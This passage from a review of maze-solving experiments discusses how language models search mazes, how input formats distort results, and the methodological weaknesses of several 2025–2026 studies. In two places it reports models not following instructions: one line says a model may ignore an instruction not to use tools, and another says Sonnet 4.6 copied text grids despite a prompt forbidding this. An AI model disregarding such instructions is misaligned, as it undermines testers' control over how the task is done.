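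*Continuous Thought Machines* reports that a recurrent maze solver's attention moves along the correct route through the maze image as the network runs. When the researchers ran it for twice as long as in training, its attention continued along the route beyond the 100 moves it had learned to output. The network receives no position information with the image, so the paper argues that it has to imagine the next part of the route to attend to it. But the attention pattern does not show which part of the network chose between branches. Other layers could have marked the solution first, with the attention only tracing it afterwards.

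*From Memories to Maps* (2025) looked for path planning in transformers that learn to reach a reward from earlier experience stored in the prompt, and did not find it. The environments were open grids and tree-shaped mazes. A model that planned by stepping through the cells between its position and the goal should need its memories of those cells when it chooses a move. Removing them had no clear effect, and the paper concludes that the models do not rely on this kind of planning in either environment. This is evidence against only one way of planning. It would not rule out a method like the greedy algorithm in *Spectral Journey*, which doesn't step through the route. The models also had to learn their surroundings from past experience and choose single actions, whereas a model like jirpy receives every connection in the prompt and writes a complete path.

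## Mazes given to general-purpose language models

A tester can describe a maze to a general-purpose language model in a prompt, without first training the model on mazes. The researchers who built jirpy knew which mazes it had trained on, chose its tokens and could read its activations. Someone testing a commercial model usually has none of these advantages and needs a control to make up for each.

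Outsiders don't know which mazes the training data contained. Newly generated mazes keep the model from recalling a stored solution, and *MazeEval* also used a type of prompt that had no published dataset. But the training data still contains descriptions of search algorithms, as any large collection of text does. A tester therefore can't tell whether the model discovered a search method, but can use paired maze edits to test whether it applies one to the maze at hand.

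An ordinary tokenizer may turn a run of wall symbols into one token and a single coordinate into several, so a model can miscount the cells even if it could plan the route. Experimenters can control for this by presenting the same maze in several formats and asking what particular cells contain before asking for a path. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a benchmark of loop-free mazes, uses four formats and varies how much of the navigation an algorithm does for the model, which helps identify the step where the model fails.

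Many models reason in text before answering, but companies often hide this text or show only a summary, so researchers can't replay it line by line as they can a Searchformer trace. They can still count the tokens, vary the reasoning budget and, if the model allows it, turn reasoning off. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Gemini 3 Flash used a median of 7,861 hidden tokens per maze, and the researchers could not turn this reasoning off.

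A model that can run code may solve the maze by writing a short search program, in which case a correct path shows only that it can program. Testers should disable tools in the interface, because a model may ignore an instruction not to use them.

Probes and interventions require access to activations, which companies rarely give for their leading models. Researchers can instead change the input, for example by closing a passage in the maze or altering a line of the model's written reasoning, and see whether the path changes as predicted.

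### Accuracy and the reasoning budget

*From Pixels to BFS* tested about twenty model configurations in March and April 2026 on 110 pictures of mazes with randomly placed walls and traps. Each model had to state whether a path existed and, if so, give its length and its moves. An answer counted only if all of this was correct. The table shows how many of the 100 main mazes, which go up to 13 by 13, some of the models solved:

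| Model | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its default hidden reasoning, solved 79.

As a baseline, a model that always answered "no path" would score 28, because 28 of the 100 mazes have no path. That is about the same as Opus 4.7's score and higher than the score of any model without reasoning.

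Without reasoning, the models usually made the opposite mistake. GPT-5.4 claimed that a path existed in 25 of the 28 unreachable mazes, but in only six at medium reasoning effort. (The paper also gives its accuracy on this question as 95%, which would allow at most five errors.) It still recognized nearly all the reachable mazes, so the improvement didn't come just from answering "no" more often. A solver has to rule out every branch to establish that no path exists, so the improvement is good evidence that the extra tokens let the model search.

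One unreachable maze provides weaker evidence. Opus misread its 9 by 9 grid as 11 by 11 and found a 14-step path through cells that were walls. GPT-5.4 answered correctly in 2.6 seconds without reasoning, which the paper attributes to better vision. But GPT-5.4 recognized only three of the 28 unreachable mazes in that setting, so one correct answer says little about its vision.

The paper also argues that GPT-5.4, without reasoning, sees the mazes well enough and fails only at planning, because it solved all eight nearly empty grids but only one of the 15 in a group with 25% walls. Nearly empty grids test whether a model can find the start and the goal, but they barely test whether it can locate walls. Giving GPT-5.4 the walls as text, still without reasoning, would show whether it fails at locating walls or at planning.

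GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved four of the ten largest mazes, which are 20 by 20. Three of those four had no path, so the model solved only one of the seven that had one. The paper attributes the low score to searches that exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens, but only two of the six failures hit that limit. In three others, the model gave the correct length of the shortest path, but its moves did not match the answer key, which lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze. Large mazes with loops can have far more than 50, and it is hard to get the length right without finding a path, so some of these three answers may have been correct.

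### Searching a written copy of the maze

In its visible reasoning on one 8 by 8 maze, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the picture into text row by row, tried a route, found a wall in the way, tried other routes and chose an 11-move path over a 15-move one. Its answer was wrong because it had copied the maze as a 10 by 10 grid.

The models did much better when they received a correct text grid instead of the picture. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 2 mazes to solving 80, and Opus 4.7 from 31 to 90. The models could evidently search a maze but had trouble reading one from an image.

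*From Pixels to BFS* concludes that high accuracy does not imply visual planning. This is right, since the Claude models reached 80 and 90 with no image. The paper also claims that the most accurate models use the same two steps, copying the maze and then enumerating paths, but the evidence for this is thinner. The visible reasoning comes from models that mostly failed on images. For the GPT models, the evidence is that accuracy rises with the reasoning budget, but a model that followed the route through the picture a few cells at a time would also need more tokens for longer routes.

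The token counts are also inconclusive. At low effort, GPT-5.5 used about 900 more tokens per maze than it did without reasoning, which is enough to copy out a 9 by 9 grid and visit each open cell once, as a breadth-first search does, but far too few to write out every possible route. The paper also reports tokens per solved maze, which exaggerates the differences between models. This figure is 22,818 for Opus 4.6 without reasoning and 1,096 for GPT-5.5 at low effort, even though Opus wrote slightly fewer tokens per maze attempted (about 910 against 1,010). The Opus figure is high because it solved only four mazes.

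The paper also reports results from a prompt that forbade text grids and step-by-step search. Sonnet 4.6 copied out the rows anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's reasoning was hidden, so nobody can tell whether it followed the prompt.

A serial search in text is planning in the sense used here, whether or not it is visual, because it works out where the branches lead. Opus 4.6 proposed whole routes and compared their lengths, which comes close to meeting the stricter criteria of Bush and colleagues. Calling the method "brute force" criticizes its efficiency. The paper also makes a comparison with people, who supposedly solve such mazes at a glance, but it includes no human test.

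This holds only if the path depends on the written search, unlike the paths of the models trained on swapped traces. Higher accuracy with reasoning doesn't prove that dependence, because the extra tokens may help only by providing more computation.

The test without reasoning is the most relevant to the question asked about jirpy, because the model must start its answer without writing anything first. Apart from the eight nearly empty grids, GPT-5.5 solved only seven of 92 mazes this way. It showed little sign of planning in its activations alone, although it could have failed partly because it misread the walls.

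### The same maze in different formats

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models the same mazes as a list of connections and as a grid of characters. They generated 50 mazes of each size by depth-first search, then opened extra passages with *p* = 0.2. These are the shares of exact matches when the prompt told the models to reason step by step, as published in April 2026:

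| Model | 5 by 5, list | 5 by 5, grid | 9 by 9, list | 9 by 9, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

Li and colleagues take the gap between formats as evidence that the models rely on format-specific habits rather than a general understanding of the maze. A model that could turn either format into the same internal map should do about equally well on both. But the grid scores are suspiciously similar across four different models. Step-by-step reasoning also raised Gemini's score on 5 by 5 lists from 8% to 86%, while its grid score stayed at exactly 34%.

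Something other than planning may therefore have lowered all the grid scores. The same route can have different coordinates in the two formats, and a mismatch in the scoring would reject correct paths from every model. Exact matching is also too strict because many of these mazes have loops, which can allow more than one correct path. Checking each path against the grid would show how much of the gap is due to scoring. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did well on character grids in the previous experiment, so at least some models can read the format.

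Li and colleagues also asked the models several questions about one maze, such as whether one cell is closer to a second cell than to a third, measured in moves through the maze. The fourth question repeated the first. Gemini usually repeated its whole breadth-first search, while Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues treat recalculation as a sign that a model does not build up knowledge of the maze. But on 5 by 5 mazes, Gemini was right 94% of the time at first and 98% on the repeat, while Claude was right 50% of the time on both, no better than guessing. A model that reuses an earlier answer can repeat a mistake, and a model that still has the maze in its prompt can recalculate the result without remembering it.

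On 9 by 9 mazes, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 70% on the first question to 42% on the identical fourth question, so its answer must have changed on at least 28% of the mazes. Its answers would not have changed if it had been using a stable map of each maze.

In another test, the models first answered two questions about the corners and centre of a maze, which were meant to help with a third. None of the models did much better or worse on the third question as a result. This is not surprising, because that question compares the distance from the top-right corner to the bottom-left corner with the distance from the top-right corner to the centre, and neither of the earlier questions requires either distance.

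Newer models show much smaller differences between formats. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, gave seven models mazes with random walls, as images and as text. A model succeeded if it reached the exit within three times the length of a reference solution, which is easier than finding a shortest path. In one setting the model wrote the whole path at once, and in the other it saw the updated board after every three moves at most. Their scores date from November 2026:

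| Model | Whole path, image | Whole path, text | Step by step, image | Step by step, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.3% | 82.2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random moves | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen had trouble counting rows and columns. Printing coordinates along the edges of the image raised its score for whole paths from 13.8% to 38.7%. GPT-6.1 had similar trouble on boards in flat colours without grid lines, where it located a marked cell 43.3% of the time, compared with 88.8% when the edges had coordinates. A wrong path from an image is therefore poor evidence about planning unless the tester has checked that the model can read the maze.

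### One move at a time

*MazeEval* (July 2025) is a closed-loop test in which the model never receives the whole maze. At each step it gets its position, the goal's position, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction and a record of everywhere it has been. It can't plan a complete route at first, so it has to explore. The mazes had no loops, and there were five of each size from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15.

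Among the eight models of that time, OpenAI's o3 solved every maze in the main test. It also solved one 30 by 30 maze and failed on one 40 by 40 maze. Claude Sonnet 4 solved nothing larger than 12 by 12, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nothing larger than 11 by 11, and GPT-4o nothing larger than 8 by 8.

Every failure came from a model visiting one cell ten times, and systematic exploration is unlikely to explain this. A depth-first explorer in a maze without loops crosses each passage at most twice, so it visits a cell at most five times, including the start of the walk. It also needs at most 2(*n*² − 1) moves, well within the limit of 3*n*². The models that failed kept returning to the same cells even though they had a written record of their moves.

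When the instructions for the same mazes were in Icelandic, the largest maze that Sonnet 4 solved was 8 by 8 instead of 12 by 12. o3 did equally well in both languages.

Closed-loop scores from 2026 vary widely with the task. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) recorded success rates of about 30% for GPT-5.5 and 40% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, based on a few runs on a single maze. In November 2026 results from *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B together solved only 6 of 150 attempts at mazes with keys, doors and switches whose workings the models had to discover. The models failed all 105 attempts in a maze with a switch and gate, although they stood on a working switch in 38 of them. This is mainly a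 failure to experiment, so it is weak evidence about the models' route-finding.

Guruprasad and colleagues also measured how much the test procedure matters, using 15 other mazes and the same three models. When given an image and a text description of the current state, the models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts. They succeeded in 11 when they had to write all their actions at once, and in 5 when they had the image without the description. The main test used images alone, which partly explains its very low score.

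### Training a language model on mazes

Fine-tuning removes some of the uncertainty about training data, because the tester supplies the mazes. *AlphaMaze* (February 2025) took a general model of 1.5 billion parameters that could not solve the mazes and trained it on 500,000 examples of 5 by 5 mazes. Half of the examples include a wrong attempt, a message to reset and then a correct solution, so the model practises recovering from a wrong branch, which jirpy never did. The trained model solved 86% of 100 new mazes, and further training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Valmeekam and colleagues used, raised this to 93%.

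With only 100 test mazes, a gain of seven points could be chance. Half of the mazes can be solved in four moves or fewer, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles long routes. The reward gives 0.2 points for each step of a correct solution, 0.5 for each valid direction token and 0.25 for using the reasoning tags properly. Taken literally, this gives more points for any valid direction than for a correct step. Both stages of training can teach the model new ways of choosing moves, so the results after either stage don't show how the original model would approach a maze.

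Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the vision component of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and leaving the language model unchanged. They used 20,000 exercises in reading Sokoban boards, which contained no mazes or solutions. The full model's success rate at writing whole paths from maze images rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. The language model must already have been able to find many of these routes, but it had been working from misread mazes.
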